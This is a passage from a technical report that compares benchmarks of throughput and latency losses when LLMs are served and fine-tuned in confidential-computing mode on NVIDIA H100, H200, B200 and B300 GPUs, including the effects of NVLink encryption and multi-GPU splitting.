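Any fixed delay also takes up a smaller share of a longer step. Verma and Drean ran Gemma 4 31B under unpatched vLLM on one B300, with eight simultaneous requests. The loss was 22 percent with prompts and answers of 128 tokens each, and 11 percent with 8,192-token prompts and 512-token answers. Larger models and bigger batches usually reduce the loss too, and the Confidential.ai paper projects that vLLM's 50 percent overhead would shrink to about 15 percent at production batch sizes. But the paper did not measure this, and in its own tests with Qwen3-8B the loss grew from 34 percent with 16 simultaneous requests to 39 percent with 64.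 A larger batch gives the scheduler more to prepare, and if a copy blocks the scheduler, the GPU may have to wait for all of that preparation.

Speculative decoding increases the slowdown. A predictor that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together, which saves time but adds traffic between CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from between 21 and 26 percent to about 70 percent. If these figures measure added time per token, the throughput loss rose from around 20 percent to 41 percent. Yin and Wang saw slowdowns of 1.3 to 2.42 times with another model that uses the technique, or throughput losses of 23 to 59 percent, with the largest loss for a single user with heavy speculation.

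A benchmark can also understate the loss if it gives the server too little work. When Yin and Wang sent GPT-OSS-120B only 1.19 requests per second, they measured a loss of 1.1 percent in confidential mode. The server had time to spare, so the result is weak evidence of how many users it could handle. A benchmark can overstate the loss too. An early run by the Confidential.ai team showed a loss of 16 percent on a workload whose actual loss was 2 percent, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. The team then rebooted before every measurement.

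### Turning the overlap off

Yin and Wang tested the scheduling explanation directly. They ran Qwen3.6-27B under vLLM on one B300, with 128 simultaneous requests. By default, vLLM uses asynchronous scheduling, in which it prepares the next step while the last step's output is still being transferred to the CPU. A command-line flag makes it wait for the output instead.

| vLLM scheduling | Normal mode (tokens/s) | Confidential mode (tokens/s) | Throughput loss |
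|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous (default) | 4,522 | 3,550 | 21.5% |
| Synchronous (after the flag) | 4,153 | 4,104 | 1.2% |

Turning off asynchronous scheduling with the flag slows the server in normal mode but speeds it up in confidential mode, because vLLM no longer spends time trying to overlap work that the hardware cannot overlap. The flag recovered 554 of the 972 tokens per second lost in confidential mode, or 57 percent. The server was still 9 percent slower than with the best setting in normal mode, but nearly all of that difference comes from synchronous scheduling, which slows the server in normal mode too. On an H200, asynchronous scheduling, the default, made almost no difference in confidential mode.

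The 57 percent figure is unstable. Yin and Wang later repeated the comparison on new virtual machines at several levels of concurrency. The flag recovered only 22 percent of the gap with 128 simultaneous requests, and none of it with 512. Most of their B300 results are single runs, made during a limited period of access to the machine.

Yin and Wang also wrote a patch of about 30 lines that moves vLLM's blocking copy to a worker thread. With 512 simultaneous requests, the patch raised throughput in confidential mode from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, against 6,020 in normal mode. It recovered about half of the lost throughput (492 of 994 tokens per second), which brought the server to 92 percent of normal. The paper's abstract and introduction mistakenly present the 92 percent figure as the upper limit of the share of the gap recovered. With 128 requests, the patch closed 31 percent of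 the gap. Yin and Wang lost access to the B300 before they could repeat the test, but a version of the patch on an H200 raised throughput by 6 to 7 percent.

Yin and Wang's profiler attributed 1.54 of 1.56 seconds of slowdown to 1,138 small copies, each of which took 1,389 microseconds instead of 32. But patches that combined these copies or reused their memory saved at most 1 millisecond of the almost 9-millisecond gap per step. The copies were probably where the program waited rather than the cause of the slowdown. Yin and Wang also estimate a fixed delay of about 330 microseconds per crossing, but that can't be true of every crossing, because in their own test a 32-byte copy from GPU to CPU took only 40 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 17 in normal mode.

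### Loading a model and restoring a KV cache

Bandwidth matters when a service moves gigabytes at a time, as it does at start-up. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights take up 59 gibibytes, onto a B300 in confidential mode. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds, or 57 seconds with eight threads. Another existing loader, fastsafetensors, took 36 seconds.

The fastest version loaded the model in 8.4 seconds by spreading the weights over a pool of eight CUDA contexts to get around the limit on each one. That time excludes creating and destroying the contexts, which takes about nine seconds in total, so the loader creates them in advance and removes them after the model is ready.

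All these times are for confidential mode, so the improvement from 287 to 8.4 seconds does not show how much time confidential mode adds. Even a single context, at the 11.3 gigabytes per second measured earlier, could move 59 gibibytes in under six seconds, so most of the 287 seconds must have gone to other work, such as reading the files and preparing the data. The improvement still lets an operator add a confidential server in seconds instead of minutes when demand rises.

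Restoring KV caches that a service has moved to CPU memory raises a similar problem. Yin and Wang restored 1.1 gibibytes per request for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. In confidential mode, the time to first token (how long a user waits for an answer to begin) rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds, an increase of 131 percent.

Lower bandwidth accounts for only about 80 of the 530 extra milliseconds. Yin and Wang attribute the rest to competition between the restored cache and the scheduler's small copies, which share the same encrypted path. Switching to synchronous scheduling cut the wait to 413 milliseconds, 2 percent above normal. A service can also move less data. On another Blackwell card, the RTX Pro 6000, vLLM was copying far more of the cache to CPU memory than it brought back. When it saved only the parts that had appeared at least twice, the data copied out fell from 2.3 gibibytes to 2.3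 megabytes, and the time to first token fell from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

### Results from other groups

Phala, Confidential.ai and Tinfoil (where Verma and Drean work) all have a commercial interest in showing that confidential inference is fast, or that they know how to make it fast. Studies by others are therefore valuable, though most cover older GPUs.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work at Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, tested a single H100 rented from Google Cloud. They report throughput drops of 17.7 percent for Mistral-7B and 21.1 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they calculate these as a percentage of throughput with confidential computing on. As a percentage of throughput with it off, the measure used in this report, the drops are 15.0 and 17.5 percent.

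They also found that the time to first token rose by 21.8 and 27.8 percent. The benchmark labels these times in seconds, with an average wait for Mistral-7B of 280 seconds in normal mode and 341 in confidential mode. If that unit is right, requests were arriving faster than either server could handle them, and the waits mostly reflect the length of the queue. The delay might be quite different on a lightly loaded service.

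A second test by Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress. In confidential mode, Qwen3-30B-A3B reached its maximum throughput of 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress, while in normal mode throughput kept rising up to 40 requests and reached 1.01 per second. At 32 requests, the median time to first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in normal mode. An operator who had tested only a lightly loaded server would not have expected this difference. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent more capacity for similar machines as a starting point.

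*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports a throughput overhead of 35 to 63 percent for Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, and a 35 to 74 percent increase in the time between tokens. The research team includes members from a university, a seller of confidential-computing software and a cloud provider. The two ranges roughly agree only if the overhead is a percentage of confidential throughput, in which case the loss relative to normal throughput would be about 26 to 39 percent. The loss shrank as the batch grew from 1 to 64. The tests used version 0.17 of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving software. Verma and Drean tested version 1.3, a much later release that NVIDIA had adapted to confidential mode, and found overheads as low as about 1 percent.

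*Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré at Stanford, compared models of different sizes on an H100. For batches of 4 to 16 requests, a 3-billion-parameter model slowed by about 28.5 percent and an 8-billion-parameter model by 4.6 percent. Averaged over all batch sizes, a 32-billion-parameter model handled only 0.3 percent fewer queries per second. As with Qwen3-8B on the B200, larger batches did not always reduce the overhead, which rose markedly at 32 requests and above. Attestation at the start of each chat added a delay of 2 to 6 seconds.

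In its own benchmark, NVIDIA measured losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent with patched SGLang on a B300 system. The model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, needs around 400 gigabytes for its weights, so it cannot fit on one B300. NVIDIA reports throughput per GPU but not how many GPUs it used, and part of the loss may come from traffic between them (see the next section). NVIDIA tuned the software for this purpose, so most customers should not expect the same results from a default installation.

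The low overheads often quoted for confidential GPUs come from *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study involving Phala. It reported an overhead below 7 percent for most queries, although Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.8 percent on an H200. For a compressed 70-billion-parameter model on an H100, the difference was too small to measure, but that model took 400 milliseconds to produce each token. On the same GPU, confidential mode added just over half a millisecond per token to the 8-billion-parameter model. That is about 7 percent of the smaller model's normal time per token, but it would be only about 0.1 percent of 400 milliseconds. As GPUs and serving software get faster, the same delay takes up a larger share of the time per token.

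| GPU and model | Serving software | Throughput loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, Qwen3-8B | SGLang, unpatched | 34–39% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* |
| B200, Qwen2.5-72B | SGLang, patched | Under 1%; up to 6.5% for some lengths | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* |
| B300, Qwen3.6-27B | vLLM, default | 21.5% | Yin and Wang |
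| B300, Gemma 4 31B | vLLM, unpatched | 11–22% | Verma and Drean |
| H200, Llama 3.1 8B | TensorRT-LLM 0.17 | About 26–39% (converted) | Schambach and colleagues |
| H100, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | Not specified | 15.0–17.5% (converted) | Wang and colleagues |
| H100, Llama 2 7B | vLLM 0.8.5 | 4–8% | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
| H100 and H200, 8B to 70B models | vLLM 0.5.4 | 0–9% | Zhu and colleagues |

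### Running the model on a CPU alone

A small model can run entirely on the CPU, inside a confidential virtual machine or an enclave. *Confidential LLM Inference*, a study from ETH Zurich, tested this with Llama 2 on Intel Xeon servers with AMX, a processor unit that speeds up matrix arithmetic. Intel provided hardware and funding for the study.

On a single processor, throughput fell by 5.5 to 10.7 percent under TDX and by 4.8 to 6.2 percent under SGX, compared with running directly on the machine. Part of the TDX slowdown comes from using a virtual machine, and TDX added 3 to 7 percent overhead compared with an unprotected virtual machine. Five other models of 6 to 8 billion parameters had overheads of 3.1 to 13.1 percent. Memory encryption has the largest effect on operations that move a lot of data.

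Larger models fare worse. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did not fit in the memory attached to one processor, so the team spread it over two. On two processors, TDX's overhead was 12 to 24 percent, and SGX's reached 230 percent. The link between the processors encrypts all traffic, and the TDX and SGX drivers did not follow instructions to keep data near the processor that uses it. The model also took longer than the team's target of 200 milliseconds per token, which was based on normal reading speed.

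The ETH team then compared the cost of generating a million tokens with Llama 2 7B on a CPU under TDX and on a confidential H100, using Google Cloud's spot prices for the CPU. For small batches, the H100 cost up to twice as much. It generates text far faster, but a single short request leaves most of its capacity idle, and the customer pays for all of it. At a batch size of 128, the costs were equal. Longer prompts removed the CPU's advantage even at smaller batch sizes. With four requests at a time, the H100 cost 86 percent more than the CPU, but doubling the prompt length gave it a 10 percent cost advantage.

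These prices date from 2025, and the model was already old then. Spot prices change often, so a buyer would have to repeat the calculation. A CPU makes most sense for a customer with a small model and few simultaneous requests, such as a clinic that summarises one short record at a time.

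## What changes when a model is split across several GPUs?

Many models, including Qwen3.5-397B, are too large for one GPU. Operators also split models that would fit on one, because several GPUs can read the weights faster and have more room for the KV cache. The GPUs then exchange intermediate results computed from users' prompts, so confidential mode has to protect this traffic too. NVIDIA changed the method of protection between the Hopper and Blackwell generations.

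### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs has its own copy of the model and handles its own share of the requests. The copies don't need to exchange data during inference.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers. The first GPU might hold layers 1 to 20 and pass its results to a second GPU that holds layers 21 to 40. The only transfers are one at each boundary between runs, from one GPU to the next.

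Tensor parallelism splits every layer. Most of a layer's work is multiplying a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W. Two GPUs can each hold half of the matrix and multiply it by half of the list:

W x = W₁ x₁ + W₂ x₂

When two GPUs split an operation, each computes only part of the result, and the parts must be added together. If one gets 3 for an entry and the other gets 5, both need the total, 8, before they can start the next operation. An all-reduce is the exchange that adds the parts and gives every GPU the total. According to Verma and Drean, it happens twice in each layer, so a model with 80 layers needs 160 all-reduces for every decode step.

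Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many separate sub-networks, or experts. A small router chooses a few experts for each token. The experts are on different GPUs, so each GPU sends its tokens to the GPUs holding the chosen experts and collects the results, an exchange called an all-to-all. The messages are often small, which makes them sensitive to delay.

Services combine these methods. A server can put a full copy of the attention layers on each GPU, so that each GPU computes attention for its own requests, and spread only the experts across GPUs. This removes the all-reduce from the attention layers but adds all-to-all traffic.

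### Hopper trusts the switches, Blackwell does not

GPUs in one server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs, and NVSwitch chips route the traffic. On Hopper, NVIDIA protects a group of GPUs with a mode called Protected PCIe. *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability* describes this mode as placing eight GPUs and four switches in one confidential virtual machine. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

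Data still passes between the CPU and the GPUs through encrypted bounce buffers, but traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted, according to NVIDIA's release notes for Hopper. NVIDIA's stated reason is performance. One customer gets the whole group of GPUs, so no other tenant shares the links between them. Someone who physically tapped the links could still read the traffic. This is also wasteful, because a customer who needs two GPUs has to take all eight.

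Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic. These newer GPUs have dedicated hardware that encrypts and decrypts at close to the speed of the link, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The switches carry only ciphertext, so they no longer have to be trusted with the data.

Customers can then share a set of switches. On a B300 server, Yin and Wang found 15 predefined partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four, four with two, and eight with one. Each GPU had 267 gibibytes of memory, so a laboratory whose model needs 400 gigabytes could rent two and leave six for others. A customer who needs three GPUs would have to rent four. Activating or deactivating a partition takes 10 to 20 seconds. Host software does this, so the operator keeps some control over where the traffic goes.

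Yin and Wang ran two confidential tenants side by side, with two GPUs each. Each tenant saw only its own GPUs, but Yin and Wang did not try to break the isolation. In a two-GPU tenant, NVLink moved 510 gigabytes per second, about 45 times what one CUDA context could send from the CPU to a GPU in confidential mode. With NVLink disabled, the GPUs' communication library fell back to an ordinary network protocol at about 10 megabytes per second, which would make tensor parallelism useless.

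Yin and Wang tested the larger partitions less. Tenants with four GPUs started and reported healthy links, but the two ran no GPU programs on them, and a fault in the host's switch software kept them from testing a tenant with eight. They also didn't compare NVLink speeds with confidential mode on and off.

### Why an encrypted switch cannot add

As well as routing traffic, NVSwitch chips can add up partial results from the GPUs. Each GPU sends its result to the switch, which sends back the total. This feature, called NVLink SHARP, is part of what NVIDIA calls multicast. It reduces traffic and the number of additions the GPUs have to do.

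The switch needs plaintext to add the GPUs' values. Encryption turns the 3 and the 5 from the earlier example into random-looking bits, and adding those bits does not produce an encrypted 8. The switch would need the GPUs' keys to find the total, and then whoever controlled the switch might be able to read the data. On Hopper, this problem does not arise because the switches are inside the trusted computing base and the traffic is plaintext. On Blackwell, confidential mode disables multicast.

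The GPUs must instead do the adding themselves over encrypted links from one GPU to another. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, can arrange them in a ring or a tree. In a ring of N GPUs, each GPU divides its partial result into N pieces. During the first N − 1 rounds, the pieces travel around the ring and each GPU adds its own contribution. During another N − 1 rounds, the finished sums travel around so that every GPU gets all of them. If the partial result has size S, each GPU sends

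2 × (N − 1) / N × S

With eight GPUs, each GPU sends 1.75 times S over 14 rounds, whereas with multicast it would send S once. Expert parallelism loses much less without multicast, because its messages go to different destinations and a switch would have little to sum.

Losing multicast can also disable software that barely depends on it. SGLang has a fused kernel that combines the all-reduce with the calculation that follows it. The kernel was written to use a multicast memory area, so in confidential mode the server fell back to slower, separate operations. NVIDIA's patch gives the kernel ordinary shared GPU memory instead. Verma and Drean recommend the same change for other kernels that use multicast only in part.

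### How much slower the links become

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured the links among four B200s, with confidential mode on and off.

| Test on four B200s | Change in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Copies by the GPUs' copy engines | 11–12% less bandwidth |
| Copies by the GPUs' compute cores | 18% less bandwidth |
| All-reduce with NCCL | 185 to 156 GB/s, or 16% less |
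| All-to-all with NCCL | 149 to 130 GB/s, or 13% less |
| Short write to another GPU | 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds, or about 4 times as long |

The paper labels both NCCL losses as 10 percent, but the speeds it reports give losses of 16 percent for all-reduce and 13 percent for all-to-all. All-reduce might slow down more because it can no longer use multicast, which helps it much more than it helps all-to-all. But the paper doesn't say whether all-reduce used multicast in normal mode, so the difference may have another cause.

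Verma and Drean found similar results on B300s. Large transfers kept 89 percent of their bandwidth, and every exchange of up to a megabyte took 10 to 15 microseconds longer. Short writes on the B200 took 10.8 microseconds longer, which is within that range.

Splitting a model across Blackwell GPUs also slows kernel submissions, even though they don't use NVLink. Verma and Drean found that the overhead doubled from one GPU to two. The Confidential.ai team reports about 31 microseconds per submission in an eight-GPU partition. If that is the full time per submission, it is twice the 15.7 microseconds they measured on one GPU. They conclude that the delay grows with the size of the partition, but they give figures only for one GPU and eight. Because Verma and Drean saw the overhead double with just two GPUs, the delay may instead come from the multi-GPU mode itself. Hopper shows no such increase,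 and nobody outside NVIDIA has explained the difference.

### From a 1.5 percent loss to a halving

These delays barely affect some servers but severely slow others. Most of the multi-GPU figures below come from Confidential.ai and Tinfoil, which sell confidential inference, and the rest come from NVIDIA. Prompt and answer lengths are given in tokens.

| Model and hardware | Serving software | How the work was split | Prompt / answer | Throughput loss | Source |
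|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, 8 B200s | SGLang, patched | Tensor, across 8 | 1,024 / 2,048 | 2.8–3.6% | Confidential.ai |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 4 B200s | SGLang, patched | Tensor, across 4 | 1,024 / 2,048 | 1.5% | Confidential.ai |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 4 B200s | SGLang, patched, overlap off | Attention across 2, experts across 4 | 4k to 32k / 256 | 9.0% rising to 14.5% | Confidential.ai |
| Qwen3.5-397B, 8 B200s | SGLang, patched, overlap off | No tensor parallelism, experts across 8 | 4k to 32k / 256 | 11.1% falling to 1.9% | Confidential.ai |
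| Qwen3.5-397B, B300s | SGLang, patched | Not stated | 1,024 or 8,192 / 1,024 | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Kimi K2.6, 8 B300s | vLLM, unpatched | Tensor, across 8 | Short and long | 30–48% | Verma and Drean |

The two lowest losses are the best supported. With 32 simultaneous requests, the Confidential.ai team repeated each measurement five times in each mode, and did this twice for the eight-GPU server. MiniMax-M2.7 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 6 billion of its 229 billion parameters for each token.

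Most of the team's other results are single runs, which can be misleading. In one series of tests with increasingly long answers, the loss fell from 14.4 percent at 256 tokens to 1.1 percent at 2,048. But the repeated measurement, at the same settings as the 2,048-token test, gave about 3 percent, and another single run at those settings gave 4.8 percent. The loss probably does shrink as answers get longer, but only to about 3 percent.

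The repeated runs also suggest that eight GPUs were too many for this model. In confidential mode, four GPUs produced 2,420 tokens per second and eight produced about 2,500. Two four-GPU servers handling 32 requests each should produce about 4,840 tokens per second, whereas one eight-GPU server handling 64 requests produced 3,943. Verma and Drean give similar advice after testing Kimi K2.6. With one request at a time, the model lost 54 percent of its throughput when split across eight GPUs and 41 percent when split across four. With 128 requests, it lost 32 percent across eight GPUs and 27 percent across four.

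The Kimi results are the worst in the table. With a single short request, the delay between tokens rose by 118 percent, and with 32 long ones it rose by 49 percent. The links don't explain all of this increase, because slow submissions and blocking copies also delay unpatched vLLM. With the adapted TensorRT-LLM, the added delay fell to as little as 1 percent. The gap between the Kimi and MiniMax figures therefore reflects software more than NVLink.

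A much larger loss has been reported for Qwen3.5-397B. gentic.news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported* attributes a 61 percent drop with SGLang to the loss of multicast and calls it permanent. The article is labelled as AI-generated and cites a GitHub ticket from the cloud company Verda, which the research firm SemiAnalysis had passed on. It doesn't link to the ticket or give the number of GPUs, the batch size or the software version, so readers can't tell what was measured, and the figure is not a sound basis for planning.

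NVIDIA measured a loss of no more than 7.5 percent with the same model after patching SGLang, so a 61 percent loss is not inevitable. But NVIDIA's comparison may understate the loss. Its baseline, the server in normal mode, ran without "enable-symm-mem", an SGLang option meant to speed up communication between GPUs, so it may have been slower than it could have been.

### Encrypted bytes or a fixed toll?

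Even a patched server loses a few percent of its performance when it uses several GPUs, and the two companies that have studied this most closely disagree about why. The Confidential.ai team blames the encryption of NVLink traffic, which they say adds a constant delay per byte. They think prefill suffers most because it sends every token of the prompt through the all-reduce. Verma and Drean blame a fixed delay on each exchange, whatever its size. Their best evidence is that Hopper, which does not encrypt NVLink, has a delay of 9 to 13 microseconds, close to Blackwell's 10 to 15. Large transfers also lost 6 percent of their bandwidth on Hopper and 11 percent on Blackwell, so encryption may not explain all of Blackwell's loss.

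Both costs could be real, and a rough formula shows when each would matter. If a step makes n exchanges and moves V bytes in total, the extra time is about

n × t + V × (1 / B_on − 1 / B_off)

where t is the toll and B_on and B_off are the bandwidths with confidential mode on and off. The B200's all-reduce speeds of 156 and 185 gigabytes per second put the cost of bandwidth at about one microsecond per megabyte. An exchange would have to carry 10 to 15 megabytes before this cost matched the toll.

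In a model with 80 layers that represents each token by 8,192 two-byte numbers, each exchange between GPUs carries about half a megabyte when the model decodes for 32 users at once. Lower bandwidth adds half a microsecond to each exchange, while the fixed delay adds at least ten. Over the 160 exchanges in a decoding step, the fixed delay adds between 1.6 and 2.4 milliseconds. When the same model reads a prompt of 8,192 tokens, each exchange carries 134 megabytes. Lower bandwidth then adds about 135 microseconds to each exchange, and the fixed delay hardly matters.

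The two groups may therefore be describing different phases. Verma and Drean mostly measured the delay between tokens, which occurs during decode, while the Confidential.ai team's explanation is about prefill. The estimate is crude because it combines measurements from two kinds of GPU and the message size in the all-reduce test is unknown.

However, neither explanation fits all of the Confidential.ai team's own data. The published tables give throughput, from which one can work out roughly how long each request took:

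time per request ≈ requests in progress × answer length / throughput

For example, 32 requests with 256-token answers at 1,088.6 tokens per second take about 7.5 seconds each. At the confidential speed of 990.3, they take 8.3 seconds, so confidential mode added 0.7 seconds. The same calculation for the team's two tests with long prompts gives these added times:

| Prompt length | MiniMax-M2.7, attention split across 2 GPUs | Qwen3.5-397B, no tensor parallelism |
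|---|---|---|
| 4k | 0.7 s | 1.2 s |
| 8k | 1.3 s | 1.1 s |
| 16k | 1.5 s | 0.5 s |
| 32k | 3.1 s | 0.8 s |

The added time grows with prompt length under tensor parallelism, as expected if encrypted bytes are the cause, but shows no upward trend without it. This supports the Confidential.ai team's explanation, though the two tests used different models and different numbers of GPUs. But the results don't support the team's claim that expert parallelism adds essentially no overhead, because at 4k tokens the server without tensor parallelism lost more performance than the server with it.

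On the eight-GPU MiniMax server, by contrast, confidential mode added 0.6 seconds to a request with a 512-token prompt and a 512-token answer, and 0.5 seconds to one with a 4,096-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer. With 32k prompts and 16 simultaneous requests, there was no measurable loss. This server used tensor parallelism across all eight GPUs, so long prompts should have sent a lot of encrypted traffic through the all-reduce. The results look more like a fixed delay for each request, perhaps somewhere in the scheduling software. NVIDIA's figures are consistent with this, with losses of up to 7.5 percent for 1,024-token prompts but no more than 3.6 percent for 8,192-token ones. They are weaker evidence, though, because NVIDIA doesn't say whether it used tensor parallelism.

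The Confidential.ai team also argues that the GPUs must be busy encrypting, because their utilisation was higher in confidential mode even where throughput was lower. But a delay in each exchange between GPUs would also raise utilisation, which usually means the share of time in which any kernel is running. A kernel waiting for data from another GPU counts as running.

A well-tuned server can apparently avoid the delay that confidential mode can add to each exchange between GPUs. With a single request, the eight-GPU MiniMax server took 5.8 milliseconds per token in normal mode. Even 60 exchanges per token, each delayed by 10 microseconds, would have increased this by a tenth, but the server was 2.4 percent faster in confidential mode, which is probably noise.

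One possible reason is that most of the delay added to each exchange comes from submitting it to the GPU. The delay is 10 to 15 microseconds, close to the 12 that confidential mode adds to a kernel submission on one B200. Verma and Drean attribute it to bookkeeping by the GPU's firmware each time it dispatches an exchange, and they expect it to be hard to remove in software. They don't report whether their test submitted each exchange separately or replayed many from a CUDA graph. If it submitted them separately, graphs would remove most of the delay, as they do for other kernels. The MiniMax server used graphs and also replaced NCCL's all-reduce kernel with its own.

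An experiment could separate these causes by changing the number of exchanges and the number of bytes independently. On one Blackwell server, with the same model and the same split, an engineer could cut every all-reduce into two halves, which doubles the exchanges but leaves the total bytes unchanged. The time added by confidential mode should then nearly double if it comes from a fixed delay per exchange, and stay the same if it comes from encryption. Sending the partial results at half the precision would halve the bytes without changing the number of exchanges. Each version would have to run both inside and outside a CUDA graph to show how much of any fixed delay comes from submission. Prefill and decode would need separate timings.

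NCCL has a setting that turns multicast off, and using it for the baseline runs in normal mode would separate the effect of losing multicast from the effect of encryption. Each measurement would need several repeats, because the effects are only a few percent and single runs vary by about two percentage points.

The best server setup depends on what causes most of the slowdown. If it is the volume of encrypted data, operators should avoid tensor parallelism for long prompts, as the Confidential.ai team advises. If it is a fixed delay on each exchange between GPUs, fewer and larger exchanges would help, and better firmware or wider use of CUDA graphs might remove most of the loss. Using no more GPUs than the model needs reduces both sources of delay.

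## What does confidential training cost, and can a job span several servers?

Training sends data over the same protected links as inference, but in different proportions. A training job repeats one step, often millions of times. In the forward pass, the model reads a batch of examples and predicts every token in it. In the backward pass, the GPUs work back through the layers and compute a gradient for each weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would change the error. A program called the optimizer then adjusts the weights slightly. According to Verma and Drean, the backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

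Training examples put little load on the encrypted path between CPU and GPU. A million tokens at four bytes each take up 4 megabytes, which cross in under half a millisecond at 10 gigabytes per second. Training also has no decode loop, so the CPU can prepare more work without first reading back a token. But the CPU still submits hundreds or thousands of kernels per step, and confidential mode delays each of them.

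The heaviest traffic is between GPUs, and its volume depends on how engineers divide the job. In data parallelism, each GPU trains a full copy of the model on its own examples, and an all-reduce then combines the gradients so that the copies stay identical. Tensor parallelism needs all-reduces inside every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. Fully sharded data parallelism gives each GPU only a slice of the weights, and the GPUs collect the missing slices from one another shortly before using them.

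The job also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights it can restart from after a crash. At 10 gigabytes per second, copying the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model off a single GPU would take 14 seconds, or about two seconds if eight GPUs each saved an eighth. These are estimates, because none of the benchmarks below includes checkpoint times.

### Eight GPUs in one server

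*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* gives the most detailed step times. The Confidential.ai team trained two in-house models on eight B200s with Megatron-core 0.19, a library for training large models across many GPUs, and TransformerEngine, which supplies fast kernels. A dense model with 41 billion parameters, split by tensor parallelism, took 13.95 seconds per step in normal mode and 15.8 in confidential mode, or 13 percent longer. A mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters, its experts spread over the eight GPUs, took 2.16 seconds in normal mode and 2.40 in confidential mode, or 11 percent longer. Throughput fell by 12 percent for the dense model and 10 percent for the mixture-of-experts model.

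Those runs used bf16, a number format with two bytes per value. With FP8, which uses one byte, confidential mode lengthened the dense model's step from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds, or 24 percent. The FP8 step was longer than the bf16 step even in normal mode. This contradicts the paper's explanation for the slowdown, which is that FP8 shortens the step without shrinking the exchanges between GPUs, so they take up a larger share of it. Confidential mode also added 3.5 seconds to the FP8 step and only 1.85 to the bf16 step, although the same exchanges should have added the same time to both. FP8 training has to track the largest values in each layer to scale numbers into the narrow format, which can add many small kernels and exchanges. Fixed delays on these may explain the larger slowdown, but the team didn't test that. The team's advice to use bf16 for confidential training is still sound for this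 model, since FP8 was slower in both modes.

The Confidential.ai team attributes the entire training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. That is hard to reconcile with its own link tests, where each all-reduce took only 19 percent longer. For this to make the whole training step 13 percent longer, communication between GPUs would have to take up about 70 percent of a normal step, with no computation running at the same time. Slow kernel submissions probably cause part of the slowdown, unless losing multicast slowed the training job much more than it slowed the link test.

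Verma and Drean measured fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new examples. They used NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel 0.5.0 on eight H200s and eight B300s, with one run per mode, and took the median throughput after a warm-up, typically over 80 to 100 steps. The table puts their results and Confidential.ai's in the same units. Verma and Drean's company and Confidential.ai both sell confidential computing, and no independent training figures from real multi-GPU hardware are available for comparison. The benchmarks NVIDIA published in 2026 cover inference.

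| Model and hardware | Kind of training | Step longer by | Throughput loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41B dense, 8 B200s | All weights, bf16 | 13% | 12% | Confidential.ai |
| 41B dense, 8 B200s | All weights, FP8 | 24% | 19% | Confidential.ai |
| 43B mixture-of-experts, 8 B200s | All weights, bf16 | 11% | 10% | Confidential.ai |
| Gemma 4 31B, 8 H200s | Full fine-tuning | 22% | 18.0% | Verma and Drean |
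| Gemma 4 31B, 8 H200s | LoRA | 48% | 32.3% | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8 B300s | Full fine-tuning | 27% | 21.0% | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8 B300s | LoRA | 42% | 29.7% | Verma and Drean |

The H200 results are further evidence that encryption between GPUs is not the main cause of the slowdown. Hopper GPUs such as the H200 don't encrypt NVLink, yet full fine-tuning still lost 18 percent on them, compared with 21 percent on Blackwell. The two tests used different models, so the comparison is loose.

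### Why the lighter method loses more

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights frozen. For a weight matrix W, the developer trains two thin matrices, A and B, and the model uses

W + B A

If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds 67 million values. At a rank of 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they hold about 131,000 values, or 0.2 percent as many.

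Training so few values saves only about a third of the arithmetic, because the forward pass still runs through the whole model and the backward pass still carries the error back through every layer. LoRA skips only calculating gradients for the frozen weights, which is about half of the backward pass. The CPU still has almost as many kernels to submit, plus some tiny ones for A and B. Verma and Drean attribute the higher performance loss to this fixed overhead being spread over less computation.

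The reported percentages allow a rough check. For Llama, confidential mode adds 27 percent to the time of a normal full fine-tuning step and 42 percent to that of a normal LoRA step. If the added time is the same in both, a normal LoRA step must take 63 percent as long as a full one, close to the two thirds that the arithmetic predicts. The same calculation gives 46 percent for Gemma, so something else must differ there, perhaps the batch size or the number of small kernels. The added time is also unlikely to be exactly equal in the two methods, since LoRA has far fewer gradients to exchange.

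LoRA is still the faster choice despite its larger percentage loss. On the same assumption, a confidential LoRA step for Llama would take 0.9 times as long as a normal full step, compared with 1.27 times for a confidential full step.

### The study that found slowdowns of 40 times

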